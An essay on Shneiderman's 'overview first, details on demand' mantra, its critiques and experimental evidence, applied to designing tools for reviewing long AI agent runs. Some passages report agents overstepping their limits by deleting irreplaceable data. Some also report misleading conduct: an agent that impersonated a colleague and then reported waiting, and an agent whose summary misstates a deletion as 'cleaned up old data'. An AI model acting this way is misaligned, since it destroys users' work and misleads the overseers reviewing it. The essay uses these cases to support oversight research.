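# "Overview first, details on demand", its critics, and the search-first alternative for reviewing long AI agent runs

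## The advice and the reviewer's task

"Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand" is a rule of thumb for designing software that people use to look through large bodies of data. It comes from *The Eyes Have It* (1996), a short paper on information visualization by Ben Shneiderman, who called it the Visual Information Seeking Mantra. Most later writers call it "the mantra". Software that follows the rule first shows a reduced view of the whole collection, then lets the user zoom in on a part and filter out what doesn't matter, and shows an item's full record only when the user asks for it.

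The mantra is also relevant to a newer job, reviewing the work of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions one after another. Agents now take hundreds of actions on a single task, and the person responsible for the result may have to look through the record for one bad action. A review tool can open with a summary of the whole record, as the mantra advises, or with a search box.

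### The mantra and its seven tasks

Shneiderman printed the mantra ten times in a row, once for each project in which he had rediscovered the principle. The evidence for it in 1996 was therefore his design experience. The paper also reports two small experiments, one with 18 chemistry students and one with 20 people who had little practice in Boolean logic, but both compared ways of querying a database, and neither tested an overview-first design against any other.

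The four parts of the mantra come from a list of seven tasks that Shneiderman expected users to perform. For the overview, he usually places a zoomed-out picture next to a close-up, with a movable box in the picture to mark what the close-up shows. One such pair works for magnifications of 3 to 30, and beyond that the designer has to add intermediate views. For zooming, users need to control both the place and the strength of the magnification, and the movement should be smooth so that they keep their sense of where they are. For filtering, sliders and buttons should change the screen within a tenth of a second, even with tens of thousands of items on display. Details on demand depend on the user first cutting the collection down to a few dozen items. Clicking one of them then opens a window with all its values.

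The slogan leaves out the remaining tasks: relate, history and extract. Relate means going from one item to others like it, as when picking a director in a film browser brings up only that director's films. History means the software records the user's actions so she can undo, replay or refine them. Shneiderman thought a single action rarely produced the desired result, and complained that most prototypes ignored this. Extract means saving the chosen items, or the settings that found them, for use elsewhere.

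Shneiderman offered the mantra as "only a starting point", not a law, in the abstract, and he repeated the remark below the ten lines that print it. He also recognized that people search a collection for different reasons. Their aims range from known-item search, in which the user wants a narrow set of items and understands well what she wants, to browsing, in which she hopes to notice unexpected patterns. His example of a picture that fails the user is a map of the United States showing a thousand cities. A foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not its location may do better with a scrolling alphabetical list. He closes the paper by saying that the exploration tools of the day still had to be "tamed and validated". The mantra still needed this too.

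The word "overview" is also ambiguous. Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011) observed that Shneiderman begins with an activity, gaining an overview, but that his examples are all displays. A person can have a mental overview without such a display, and can look at the display without forming one.

### Three ways to show a whole and a part

*A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces* (Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson, 2008) sorts interfaces that show both the whole and a part by how they separate the two views. An overview+detail interface separates them in space, as PowerPoint does by keeping a column of small slides beside the slide the user is editing. A pan and zoom interface separates them in time, with one view that the user moves and magnifies, as when someone enlarges a page in Adobe Reader to read a footnote and then shrinks it to find the next heading. A focus+context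 interface combines them in a single view that enlarges the part of interest and compresses the surroundings. In the Dock of Apple's Mac OS X, for example, the icons grow as the cursor comes near.

Each has drawbacks. Two views side by side take up room and make the user work out how they fit together. With pan and zoom, the user has to remember one view while looking at the other. Focus+context distorts the display, so an icon in the Dock can appear away from where a click selects it, and Shneiderman put the magnification of such prototypes at only about 5 times. Cockburn and colleagues add a group of techniques that mark items without changing their sizes, such as the ticks some programs draw along a scrollbar wherever a search term occurs.

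All of these can be used to read a long text, which Shneiderman classed as one-dimensional data, along with program code and alphabetical lists. The record of an agent's work is such a text. A column of step titles with the selected step shown in full beside it is overview+detail. A list in which the reader unfolds one step while the others stay closed is a simple form of focus+context.

### What a reviewer of an agent run looks for

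An agent run is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results that an agent produces on one task. A tool call is the model's request to another program, for example to read a file or run a command. The trace is the record of the run that a reviewer can read. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes it as "the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". Other names for it in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, are "transcript" and "trajectory". Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its run by reporting that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

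A step is one action by the agent and its result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, divide each step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment sends back. Their runs average 28 steps for repairing software and 33 for work in a computer terminal. Other collections have longer runs. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) average 156 recorded steps, and runs in the heaviest setting of *UltraHorizon* (2025), a test of agents on very long tasks, average more than 400 tool calls.

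The faulty step is the step whose error makes the result wrong or does the harm. Fault localization means identifying that step in a run that someone knows or suspects went wrong. There may be little evidence to prompt suspicion. Rahman and colleagues describe a real run in which an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved because the project was built. In general, a good result gives little assurance that a run was free of errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 36.9% of successful runs contained process errors, although these evidently did not spoil the final answer.

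Long runs can also contain very little that matters. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell a run of 98 actions in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead, it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. Only two of the 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the problem.

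Finding such a step is a different job from understanding the run. Someone who wants to understand the run needs to know what the task was, roughly what the agent did and in what order, and how it ended. She can learn all of that while skipping most of the steps. Someone looking for a faulty step has to find that one step, and understanding the other 399 does not make up for missing it. The two jobs overlap, because judging that a deletion was a mistake takes some knowledge of what the agent was supposed to keep.

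This reviewer doesn't quite fit on Shneiderman's range from known-item search to browsing. She wants a single item, as in known-item search, but bad steps aren't labeled, so she lacks the well-understood description that makes such a search easy. If she can guess what kind of step it is, such as a deletion, she is close to the foreigner who knows the name New Orleans. If she has no guess, she is closer to someone browsing.

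### A run of 400 steps

An invented case illustrates the difference. A research group asks an agent to tidy its data folder, which holds a directory in current use, survey_2025, and a superseded copy, survey_2025_old. At step 112 of 400, the agent writes the path of the directory to remove into a settings file but leaves off the ending "_old". At step 287 it deletes the directory at that path, survey_2025. The command succeeds and prints nothing, and the agent sorts and renames files for the rest of the run. A 20-line summary of the run includes the line "cleaned up old data".

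The invented case is long, but its proportions are ordinary. The wrong path begins at step 112 of 400, or 28% of the way through the run. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure showed a median of 67% of the run later. These figures are rough because a language model did the labeling. The invented case is more extreme when counted in steps. It has 288 steps after step 112, whereas the median in *LongRCA Bench* is 48, and only 28.4% of its runs have more than 100.

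By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the faulty step is 112 rather than 287, because they look for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which is never repaired, and they exclude later steps that merely carry the error out. The instructions for a language model in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) define an error as critical if the run could have succeeded without it. Both steps meet this definition, because either a correct path at step 112 or a look inside the directory just before step 287 would have saved the data. The instructions then give preference to the earlier step.

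Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, avoid the choice by marking three points in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent no longer recovers, and the first visible sign that something is wrong. In the invented run, the decisive error is at step 112, and the agent is beyond recovery after step 287, because until then a corrected path would have been enough. There may be no visible sign, since the deletion printed no message. The real runs they marked, 1,184 failures in a computer terminal, went wrong faster. Half had made the decisive error by step 7, were beyond recovery by about step 12 and showed some visible sign by about step 16.

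Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace the reader's judgment with a measurement. They restart the agent many times from points along its failed run and count how often it succeeds from each one. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t), and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. If the tidying agent's chance is 0.9 before step 112, 0.3 after it, and 0 after step 287, the losses are 0.6 and 0.3, so step 112 is decisive. But an agent that usually lists a directory before deleting it would often catch the slip, so its chance after step 112 might still be 0.7. The losses would then be 0.2 and 0.7, and step 287 would be decisive.

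People don't agree much more than the definitions do. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labeled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Regardless, a reviewer of the invented run needs step 287 to know what is gone and step 112 to know what to correct.

Suppose she starts from the summary. She sees 20 lines for 400 steps, a reduction of twenty to one, which is within the range that Shneiderman thought a single overview could handle. But unlike a zoomed-out map, which shrinks everything equally, a summary leaves some things out and rewords what it keeps. The line "cleaned up old data" fits what the group asked for. Only the word "old" is false, and she can't check it because the line gives no path. The mantra calls for details on demand, so she can open that line and see the steps behind it, perhaps 50 of them, with step 287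 in the middle. But if the line raises no doubt, she closes the trace with a fair idea of how the agent worked and does not learn that the survey data are gone.

Suppose she starts by searching for deletions instead. She needs a reason to do this, perhaps a habit of checking what an agent removed or the word "cleaned" in a summary. A tidying job might contain 25 deletions. The tool lists each with its path, and in a search-first design, where the user begins with a query, it also shows the neighboring steps. Of the 25 deletions, 24 removed temporary files, duplicates and empty folders, and the other removed survey_2025. The list doesn't show how the run went or why the agent was deleting anything. She has to know that survey_2025 was the directory in use and notice the missing ending among 25 similar lines. Step 112 wrote a settings file and deleted nothing, so she needs a second search,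 for the path, to find it. The results also depend on her search terms. If the agent had removed the directory through a script with a harmless name, the same search would have returned the other 24 deletions with no sign that one was missing.

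## How the advice was cited and what "overview" means

Shneiderman offered the mantra as a starting point, but others soon treated it as more than that. Later, one pair of researchers collected the works that cite his 1996 paper, and another pair counted the ways researchers use the word "overview".

### From description to rule

Craft and Cairns (2005), in *Beyond Guidelines*, found at least 52 citations of the paper in journals, conference proceedings, master's theses and doctoral dissertations. They noted why each author cited the mantra and sorted the works into groups. Of the 52, 34 present new software, 7 propose design methods, 6 deal with evaluation, 4 are schemes for classifying visualizations, and 1 is an editorial that lists the paper without discussing it. The bibliography lists one of the 34 software papers twice, and Shneiderman wrote or co-wrote two of the others, so the sample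 is a little smaller and less independent than the count suggests.

The software papers all use the mantra to justify a design. The designers of a document analysis tool called it "a central principle for information visualization". Another group described how their program implemented each part of the mantra, but this was unusual. Many authors never specify how they used it, and they rarely explain why they chose it over other guidelines. Craft and Cairns presume that they did so partly because of Shneiderman's reputation and a shortage of other clear advice.

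The six evaluation papers used the mantra as a standard for judging displays and did not test it. Wiss and Carr, for example, checked which of Shneiderman's seven tasks each of three 3D displays of hierarchies supported. A display without an overview is marked down in such a check whether or not users would have missed having one.

Wiss and Carr wrote that information visualization "should support" the seven tasks. Craft and Cairns suspect that Wiss and Carr didn't know of Shneiderman's caveat that his ideas were "descriptive and explanatory" rather than prescriptive. On their account, the description in effect became a rule because designers of new tools kept citing the mantra to justify their approach. But Shneiderman's 1996 paper gave readers some grounds for treating it as a rule. He wrote that information visualization interfaces support some overview strategy, "or should", and recommended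 looking for adequate ones.

Craft and Cairns knew of no obvious study that had validated the mantra. They conceded that "For most designers, the Mantra works", because people who followed it had built interesting and useful software. That is a fair reason to keep using it, but weaker evidence that it is right, since it involves no comparison with similar software built around a different starting point. They also pointed out that a designer can't learn from the mantra whether a program needs every part of it, which parts to give up when the screen or the task forces a choice, or whether it suits every type of data.

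Their own argument for starting with an overview is not based on an experiment. They write that some patterns are visible only when the whole is in view, and that a user who spots the important features early can filter out the rest. This works if the important feature is visible in the overview, like a spike in a year of sales figures. In the invented run from the previous section, the deletion of survey_2025 would not stand out in an overview because it looks like the 24 harmless deletions.

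A review of citations can show what people used a paper for and how often they gave reasons, but it can't show whether the advice is good, because people can cite sound advice carelessly. It can also miss evidence, since researchers may test an overview without citing the 1996 paper. Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant published an experiment on zoomable interfaces with and without an overview in 2002, three years before *Beyond Guidelines*, which doesn't list it in its bibliography. Such an experiment can provide evidence on whether an overview helps, but not on whether it should come first.

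### Two meanings of one word

Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011), in *The notion of overview in information visualization*, searched for the word "overview" instead of citations of the advice. They found it in the title or abstract of 99 of the 3,945 papers that three journals and two conference series published from 2000 to 2008. They dropped the papers that used the word only in passing, for instance to announce an overview of some research, and kept 60, which contained 1,391 sentences with the word.

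The two researchers classified a fifth of the sentences and settled their differences, then classified the rest separately. Their agreement on the rest had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 1,126 sentences (81%), "overview" meant a piece of the interface. In 190 (14%), it meant something the user gets or has, as in "users always have a complete overview of the document". The other 75 (5%) were unclear or used the word in an unrelated sense.

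Most of the 60 papers never define "overview". Nine use the mantra as their definition, and none cites any other. The mantra is a poor definition because it is an instruction about what to show first. A designer could follow it exactly without any idea of what a person with an overview knows. When Hornbæk and Hertzum translate "overview first" into the terms of their own model, it means only that the user becomes aware of some aspect of the data when starting a task.

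### The model applied to an agent run

Hornbæk and Hertzum's model is a single sentence with blanks: an overview is an awareness of some aspect of a body of data, acquired by some process at some time, useful for some task with some outcome, and provided by a display that shrinks the data in some way. The table lists the kinds they distinguish for each blank and the number of sentences that mention each kind. The examples come from the invented run, with its wrong path at step 112 and its deletion at step 287. Most sentences fill in few of the blanks, so the numbers don't add up to 1,391.

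| Blank in the model | Kinds, with number of sentences | Examples for the reviewer of the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect | content (27), structure (31), changes (4) | what the steps did; which steps depend on step 112; which files existed before and after |
| Process | cues that the eye picks up without effort (9), reception (67), active creation (52) | a red mark beside each deletion; reading the summary; opening steps and piecing the story together |
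| Time | at the start of a task (32), throughout it (31) | before opening any step; again after each discovery |
| Task | monitoring (2), navigating (5), exploring (10), understanding (9), planning (2) | watching a live run; going to step 287; hunting for a bad step; learning how the agent worked; deciding what to restore |
| Outcome | good performance (24), satisfaction (16) | she finds the wrong deletion; she feels sure of her verdict |
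| Way of shrinking | geometric (12), semantic (35) | 400 thin lines, one for each step; a 20-line summary |
| Display | static (310), dynamic (25), manipulable (29) | a fixed summary; an outline that changes as she filters the trace; an outline that she drags to move through the trace |

Only four sentences concern changes, which are what matter to this reviewer. A list of the files before and after the run would show that the directory is missing, although it contains none of the agent's steps. A smooth summary may also leave her satisfied with a check that failed.

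Hornbæk and Hertzum disagree with Shneiderman's listing of gaining an overview as a task in its own right. They hold that people want an overview for some further purpose, and that what counts as one depends on that purpose. To judge whether an agent took a sensible approach, a reviewer needs to see its phases in order. A reviewer who fears that the agent destroyed something needs to see everything it deleted or overwrote, which is close to what a search for deletions returns.

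### Why a display does not guarantee an overview

Visualization researchers often treat an overview display and the user's awareness as the same thing, and seem to assume that a user whose interface includes an overview will have one. Hornbæk and Hertzum found that a small majority of the sentences about acquiring an overview describe it as reaching the user without effort, because the interface "provides", "gives" or "offers" it. In the others, users gain, construct or extract it. Hornbæk and Hertzum object that the passive wording leaves out how users form an overview. If people build an overview by working with a display, one person may get an overview from a display and another may not, for example because one knows the subject better.

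Suppose two people read an outline of the tidying run that includes the line "removed survey_2025". The researcher who collected the survey recognizes a disaster, while a colleague from another project notices only a folder with last year's date on it and reads on. Only the researcher learns what happened to the data, though both read the same outline.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Guidance in Data Visualization Systems* (2024), domain experts arranged several charts into a story and wanted a "big picture" first. Yet over half of them never scrolled vertically through the overview heatmap, a grid in which colors stand for values, and the participants voted it one of the least intuitive charts. The study's explanation is that the heatmap displayed an overwhelming amount of information.

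A person can also have an overview without being shown one. Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant suggested that a map with several levels of detail might provide an implicit overview, because users memorize the space as they move around it. Similarly, whoever set up the data folder has an overview of the folder, though not of the run, before opening the trace.

Few researchers have measured how often a display gives its users an overview. Of the 60 papers that Hornbæk and Hertzum studied, 22 contain no evaluation, 13 contain an informal one and one contains a field study. The other 24 report laboratory experiments, and only 11 of these measured users' awareness at all closely, through what they remembered or the quality of an essay or plan they produced. Most tasks involved finding or exploring something, and the navigation tasks were brief, with a median of 80 seconds. In six papers, people looked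 for a concrete but ill-defined object, such as the most influential paper in a citation database, which is the closest these tasks come to searching for a faulty step in an agent run. Hornbæk and Hertzum conclude that users tend to like overview displays, but that the effect on performance is unclear.

They recommend borrowing methods from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. One method is to interrupt people at work and question them about the situation. Slaney and Russell questioned people about a collection of 300 articles after they had spent 5 minutes with it and again after 15. Pirolli and colleagues asked users of a text browser to draw a tree of the topics in its collection. The designer of a review tool could likewise hide the trace after five minutes and ask the reviewer which directories the agent removed.

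### When the overview should come

The mantra puts the overview at the beginning, but the literature that Hornbæk and Hertzum read is almost evenly split on when users need one. They counted 32 sentences in which the user acquires an overview at the start of a task and 31 in which she maintains it throughout. Eight of the 32 cite the mantra. Spence, who wrote a textbook on information visualization, lets overview and detail alternate. Edward Tufte, who writes about statistical graphics, doesn't oppose the two, and his advice to designers is "to clarify, add detail".

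Psychology doesn't settle the order either. Some studies found that people perceive the global features of a scene earlier, or with less effort, than the local ones, which favors starting with the whole. Others found that people gain adequate awareness by continuing to work with details. Hornbæk and Hertzum leave the question to future research and ask for designs that help users recreate an overview as they go.

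One experiment they describe suggests that the best display may also change during a task. Burns (2000) gave people the same information about an industrial process, either in one integrated display or spread over four. People detected anomalies faster with the four displays, but diagnosed them faster and more accurately with the integrated one. The reviewer of the tidying run has to both notice the deletion and explain it, and a tool that helps her notice it may be a poor one for explaining it.

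### The mantra since then

Before Hornbæk and Hertzum's review, Lam and Munzner (2010) had already made the advice conditional in *A Guide to Visual Multi-Level Interface Design*. They reviewed 22 studies of interfaces that show data at several levels of detail, and began by asking when such interfaces are useful. One of their guidelines is that the higher levels should display only information relevant to the task. The reviewer of an agent run must therefore, again, decide what she is looking for before anyone designs the summary.

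*Studying Visualization Guidelines According to Grounded Theory* (2020) describes the mantra as widely adopted and cites a mathematical proof of its "zoom" part. That proof doesn't settle whether to start with an overview. The paper also mentions applications in which people sometimes prefer details first, and says these exceptions have improved researchers' understanding of the mantra's rationale.

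Despite the exceptions, Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2025) still present the mantra as a standard paradigm in *Time Series Information Visualization*, a survey with 219 references. They rank it among the most "widely recognized theoretical concepts" in visual data exploration. They also give a good reason to see the whole first, which is that an analyst who sees only part of a series may mistake a local peak for the highest one. A reviewer who sees only part of an agent run can make the same kind of mistake, such as being alarmed that the agent deleted a folder when it had created that folder ten steps earlier.

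Ortigossa and colleagues draw on Craft and Cairns to explain zooming and details on demand, but leave out the call for validation in that discussion. They do note that few studies have evaluated what interactive techniques contribute. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) comes closer to treating the matter as open. It presents the mantra alongside a rival order, "Details First, Show Context, Overview Last", for experts who already have a rich overview of their data, and describes a continuing search for which order suits which context.

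Designers still cite Shneiderman much as they did before 2005. *Visualizing a Collective Student Model for Procedural Training Environments* (2025) takes his tasks as a list of what users should be able to do with a diagram of students' actions. Under "zoom" it includes a search box, which moves the view to the state that matches the action the user typed. So even a design that follows his list can let the user begin with a query.

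Software for reading the output of AI systems now uses the same vocabulary. *TraceView* (2026), a viewer that draws an agent run as a graph, cites "details on demand principles" for the panel that opens when the user selects a step. *ReTrace* (2025), a viewer for the reasoning of language models, lets readers go from an overview of the phases to summaries and then to the raw steps. *AgentStepper* (2026) uses a language model to condense each event in a run into one sentence, to "provide agent developers with a comprehensive overview". In Hornbæk and Hertzum's scheme, that phrase belongs under reception, because it describes the developer as having an overview before she has read anything.

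## Experiments with and without an overview

Hornbæk and Hertzum called the effect of overview displays on performance unclear because experiments have produced conflicting results. In some, people worked much faster with an overview, and in others they were slower or it made no difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks and in what researchers gave people instead of an overview.

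### When the alternative was a scrollbar

The clearest results in favor of overviews come from early experiments. *Usability of Information Visualization*, Hornbæk's doctoral thesis (2001), describes two of them. Beard and Walker (1990) had people find words in a tree of 280 words and move repeatedly from one side of the tree to the other. People who could drag a box in a small overview window finished significantly faster than people who had only scrollbars.

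North and Shneiderman (2000) gave 18 people population data in text form. One version of the program showed only the details. Another added an overview that had no connection to the details, and a third coordinated the two, so that selecting something in one view immediately changed the other. People were 30 to 80% faster with the coordinated version than with the details alone, and more satisfied with it. In a trace viewer with this kind of coordination, clicking a step's title in an outline would bring up that step in the pane beside it.

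In both experiments, the people without an overview had to scroll. This is a weak comparison, because scrolling doesn't let people zoom out to see more of the data at once. The overview's advantage was smaller when the alternative allowed zooming. Ghosh and Shneiderman (1999) tested 14 people on LifeLines, a program that shows a person's history on a timeline. Its data is more like an agent run than a map is. People were only marginally slower with a zooming version than with overview+detail, and equally satisfied.

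Schaffer and colleagues (1996) asked 20 people to find a broken link in a telephone network and reroute the network around it. Participants took 58% longer with zooming than with a fisheye view, a form of focus+context. Rerouting depends on what surrounds the broken link, which stays on the screen in a fisheye view but not in a zoomed-in view. Neither version had a separate overview window, so the result favors showing nearby context over zooming but provides little evidence about overviews.

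### Maps that people could zoom

Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant (2002), in *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces*, compared the overview with a stronger alternative, a map that people could drag and magnify up to 20 times. The 32 participants, most of them students of computer science or engineering, used a map of Washington State and a map of Montana. They could drag and magnify both, but each person had an overview window for only one. This window sat in the corner, was a sixteenth the size of the main view, and had a movable box that marked the part on display. Participants did ten tasks on each map. Five tasks gave the name of an object and its county, and the other five required scanning a larger area, for example to find the first airport east of a certain county.

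The overview window made no difference to accuracy. On the Washington map, tasks took 22% longer with the window, averaging 84.2 seconds compared with 68.8 without it. On the Montana map, the times were almost the same, at 105.9 seconds with the window and 107.8 without. Finding the airport on the Washington map took about 122 seconds with the window and 82 without, and one of the comparison tasks showed a similar gap, although the researchers had expected the window to help most when people compared places or scanned large areas. People also remembered the places on the Washington map better when they had worked without the window.

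The difference between the maps is probably due to their labeling. The Washington map showed county names from the start, city names at 5 times magnification and the names of smaller landmarks at 10 times, so people could orient themselves in the main view wherever they were. The Montana map had all 806 labels in one size, which was comfortable to read only at about 7 times magnification. But the maps also showed different states, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. If the labeling was responsible, a trace with headings for its phases and sub-phases in the running text would have less need for a separate outline.

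Despite these results, Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant expected that most interfaces should provide an overview. They thought designers could leave it out where time was short, the data contained good cues for navigation and the zooming worked well.

### Trees with marked nodes

Everyone in the map experiment could zoom, so it could not show whether an overview might help more with another way of moving around. In *An Evaluation of Pan&Zoom and Rubber Sheet Navigation*, Nekrasovski, Bodnar and colleagues (2006) varied the navigation method and the overview separately. Half of their 40 participants used pan and zoom. The others used a form of focus+context that stretches part of the picture as if it were drawn on a rubber sheet with its edges tacked down. Some people in each half also had an overview window. All of them compared distances between nodes in a large tree.

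Pan and zoom was faster and took less mental effort than the rubber sheet, with or without the overview. The overview did not appear to improve performance, though people still considered it beneficial. An unfinished draft of the paper, *An Evaluation of Overview+Detail and Focus+Context Interfaces with Guaranteed Visibility*, gives more detail. Each person answered 35 questions about the tree, which showed how almost 6,000 species and groups of animals are related. Setting aside the other factors, the overview accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in times. It made no significant difference to errors, which averaged 1.6 per person, but people without it reported more physical effort. With about ten people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the estimated effect is close to zero.

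There is reason to expect little from an overview here, because the software always showed people where their targets were, which is one of the main things an overview is supposed to do. The nodes they had to compare were colored. On the rubber sheet these nodes never shrank away completely, and in pan and zoom an arc at the edge of the screen pointed to any that were outside it. A trace viewer could do the same for deletions by marking each one along the edge of the screen. The reviewer of the invented run would then see 25 marks, one of them at step 287, without needing an outline. But the marks would cover only the kinds of step that the designer had thought of, and the wrong path at step 112 would have none.

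### Matrices whose details are hidden

Yang, Nobre and colleagues (2022), in *The Pattern is in the Details*, compared all three ways of showing a whole and a part: focus+context, overview+detail, and pan and zoom. They used grids of 50 by 50 or 100 by 100 cells. Each cell held five values from successive moments but showed only one, as a shade of gray. People had to enlarge a cell to see all five as a small line chart. The focus+context version used a fisheye lens, which had done best in an earlier test of four lenses with 48 people. Another 45 people, recruited online, then used all three versions on three tasks.

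In the Locate task, participants went to a marked cell and identified the shape of its chart. In the Search task, they searched a marked block of 7 by 7 cells for the one with the highest value. In the Context task, they opened a marked cell, picked the moment when its value peaked, and then found the largest dark cluster in the whole grid at that moment. The table gives the average times in seconds.

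| Task | Pan and zoom | Focus+context | Overview+detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | 12.1 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Search | 14.5 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| Context | 16.5 | 18.4 | 15.8 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions. Overview+detail was the slowest in Locate and Search. In Context it was significantly faster than focus+context and slightly faster than pan and zoom, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

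The gap in the Search task comes mostly from how many details fit on the screen. Overview+detail and the lens showed the charts of 3 by 3 cells at a time, so a person needed at least nine window positions to cover the block's 49 cells. Pan and zoom could show the charts of roughly 10 by 10 cells, so the whole block fit on one screen. Yang and colleagues note that a larger detail view would probably have helped overview+detail, though it would have taken more screen space. The 26.3 seconds are therefore partly due to the small window, and a different design could have reduced them.

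Despite the task's name, participants scanned the cells and did not type a query. The researchers chose the shade of gray so that it gave no hint of which cell was the right one. The task therefore resembles the reviewer's position when she has read "cleaned up old data" and opens the line to find 50 steps behind it. She knows from the summary where to look, but it can't help her any further. The number of steps she can read without clicking then matters, so a viewer that unfolds them one at a time would serve her badly. She is worse off than the participants, who knew that the block contained a highest value and would recognize it when they saw it.

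### Reading a document

A reviewer reads a trace more than she navigates it, so the experiment closest to her work is one on reading, which Hornbæk ran with Erik Frøkjær. Twenty computer science students read 8- to 14-page journal articles on object-oriented software development in three versions of an electronic reader, spending about an hour and 45 minutes with each version.

The linear version presented the article as one long scrolling text. The overview+detail version added a pane beside the text that showed the whole article shrunk to about a seventeenth of its length. The pane's headings stayed large enough to read, a box marked the reader's place, and clicking anywhere in the pane scrolled the text to that point.

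The fisheye version opened with most of the article too small to read. It left the abstract, the headings, and the first and last paragraphs of each section at normal size, on the theory that writers tend to put the main points at the beginning and end. Readers could click a shrunken passage to enlarge it, or enlarge everything at once from a menu. In all three versions, readers could also highlight every occurrence of a word.

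Students did two kinds of task. In the essay task, they read an article and then, without it, wrote a page on its main ideas and about a page of comments. Afterward, they answered six unannounced questions about the article. In the other kind, they answered six questions one at a time with the article open.

| Average result | Linear | Fisheye | Overview+detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent reading for the essay | 44.4 | 37.4 | 44.5 |
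| Essay grade, from 0 to 4 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.47 |
| Unexpected questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 4.58 |
| Minutes per question with the article open | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Grade per question with the article open, from 0 to 4 | 1.99 | 2.04 | 2.08 |

Students wrote better essays after reading with overview+detail than with the linear version, and the reading took them no longer. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an overview helps people understand a text, but it depends on one grader, Hornbæk himself, who did not know which version each student had used. When the students graded a sample of one another's essays and their own, the grades did not differ significantly between versions.

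When students answered questions with the article open, they took 20% longer per question with the overview than with the linear version, and their answers were no better. Logs of what they had on screen show that they used the overview to jump straight to an answer but often kept exploring after reading a satisfactory one, which may explain the extra time.

Of the versions in these experiments, the fisheye comes closest to applying the mantra to text, since it opens with a reduced view and supplies the details on request. Students using it began by getting their bearings in the document in 9 of 19 essay tasks, for 11 minutes on average. With each of the other versions, they did so in only 4 tasks, for about 7 minutes. With the fisheye version, students then read through the article in order for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 37 for the linear version and 39 for overview+detail.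 They finished 16% sooner, but they answered significantly fewer of the unexpected questions correctly than with either of the other versions.

About half the students said they disliked depending on an algorithm to decide which parts mattered. They followed it anyway, and spent 30% less time on the sections it had shrunk than they did in the other versions. Hornbæk suggests that some of them had committed too early to the software's picture of the article.

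The unexpected questions are the part of the experiment that matters most for reviewing a run, because they measured what people picked up while reading for another purpose. A reviewer with no particular suspicion also depends on noticing things she was not looking for. A fisheye view of the tidying run that kept the first and last steps of each phase readable would leave step 287 folded, since it is in the middle of its phase. She could unfold it, but the students' behavior suggests that she would give it less attention than if it had been open from the start.

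The comparison with journal articles has limits. Writers of journal articles put their main points at the beginnings and ends of sections. Traces aren't arranged that way, and a fatal command is as likely to be in the middle of a phase as at either end, so folding by position should do more harm there. On the other hand, a large part of many traces is repetitive output that a reviewer can safely skip, which is less true of journal articles. The unexpected questions also tested what students remembered of an article, not whether they could find a mistake in it, and memory is only a rough substitute for noticing that a step is wrong.

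An older experiment on text had a better result for an overview. People performed 25% better with Superbook, an electronic manual from the 1980s, than with the paper manual. But Superbook offered both an expandable table of contents and a way to look up words, and the comparison was with paper, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the table of contents.

### Why a second view can slow people down

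One drawback of an overview is the effort of switching between it and the details. A person has to move her eyes, and often the mouse, and then work out which part of one view corresponds to which part of the other. Twelve of the 45 people in the matrix experiment complained of having to do this matching in their heads. In the map experiment, people used the overview window in 55% of the tasks that had one, and those tasks took about 20% longer than those in which they didn't use it. The more often they moved between the windows, the longer they took.

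This last finding is weak evidence that switching to the overview lengthens a task. People who are having trouble have more reason and more time to switch, so a long task could just as easily cause the switching. Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant claim only modest support for the idea that switching lengthens tasks.

They also note that the movable box in the overview window was hard to grab with a mouse. At 20 times magnification, well within Shneiderman's limit for a single overview, it was 13 pixels by 10. People panned 51% farther in total when they had the window. In a viewer that draws 400 steps in a column 800 pixels high, each step gets two pixels, so a reviewer who wants step 287 can easily land on 285.

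Overviews may also distract people, though the evidence depends on the kind of overview. In the map experiment, people who ignored the overview window were about as fast as people who didn't have it, so its presence alone did little harm. That window contained nothing to read, unlike the overview of the articles and a map of the topics in a document collection that Hornbæk and Frøkjær tried with six people. Those six sometimes browsed the topic map aimlessly and seemed to lose track of what they were looking for, and searches with it took 31% longer than searches with typed commands. A summary of an agent run is all text, so it is more likely to draw attention than the window on the maps.

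Whether this is bad depends on the reader's goal. A student who has found the answer to her question gains nothing by reading on, but a reviewer who doesn't know what kind of mistake she is looking for may find it only by wandering. Hornbæk himself remarks that longer times can be desirable when the aim is fuller exploration. None of these experiments measured whether people who wandered found things that others missed.

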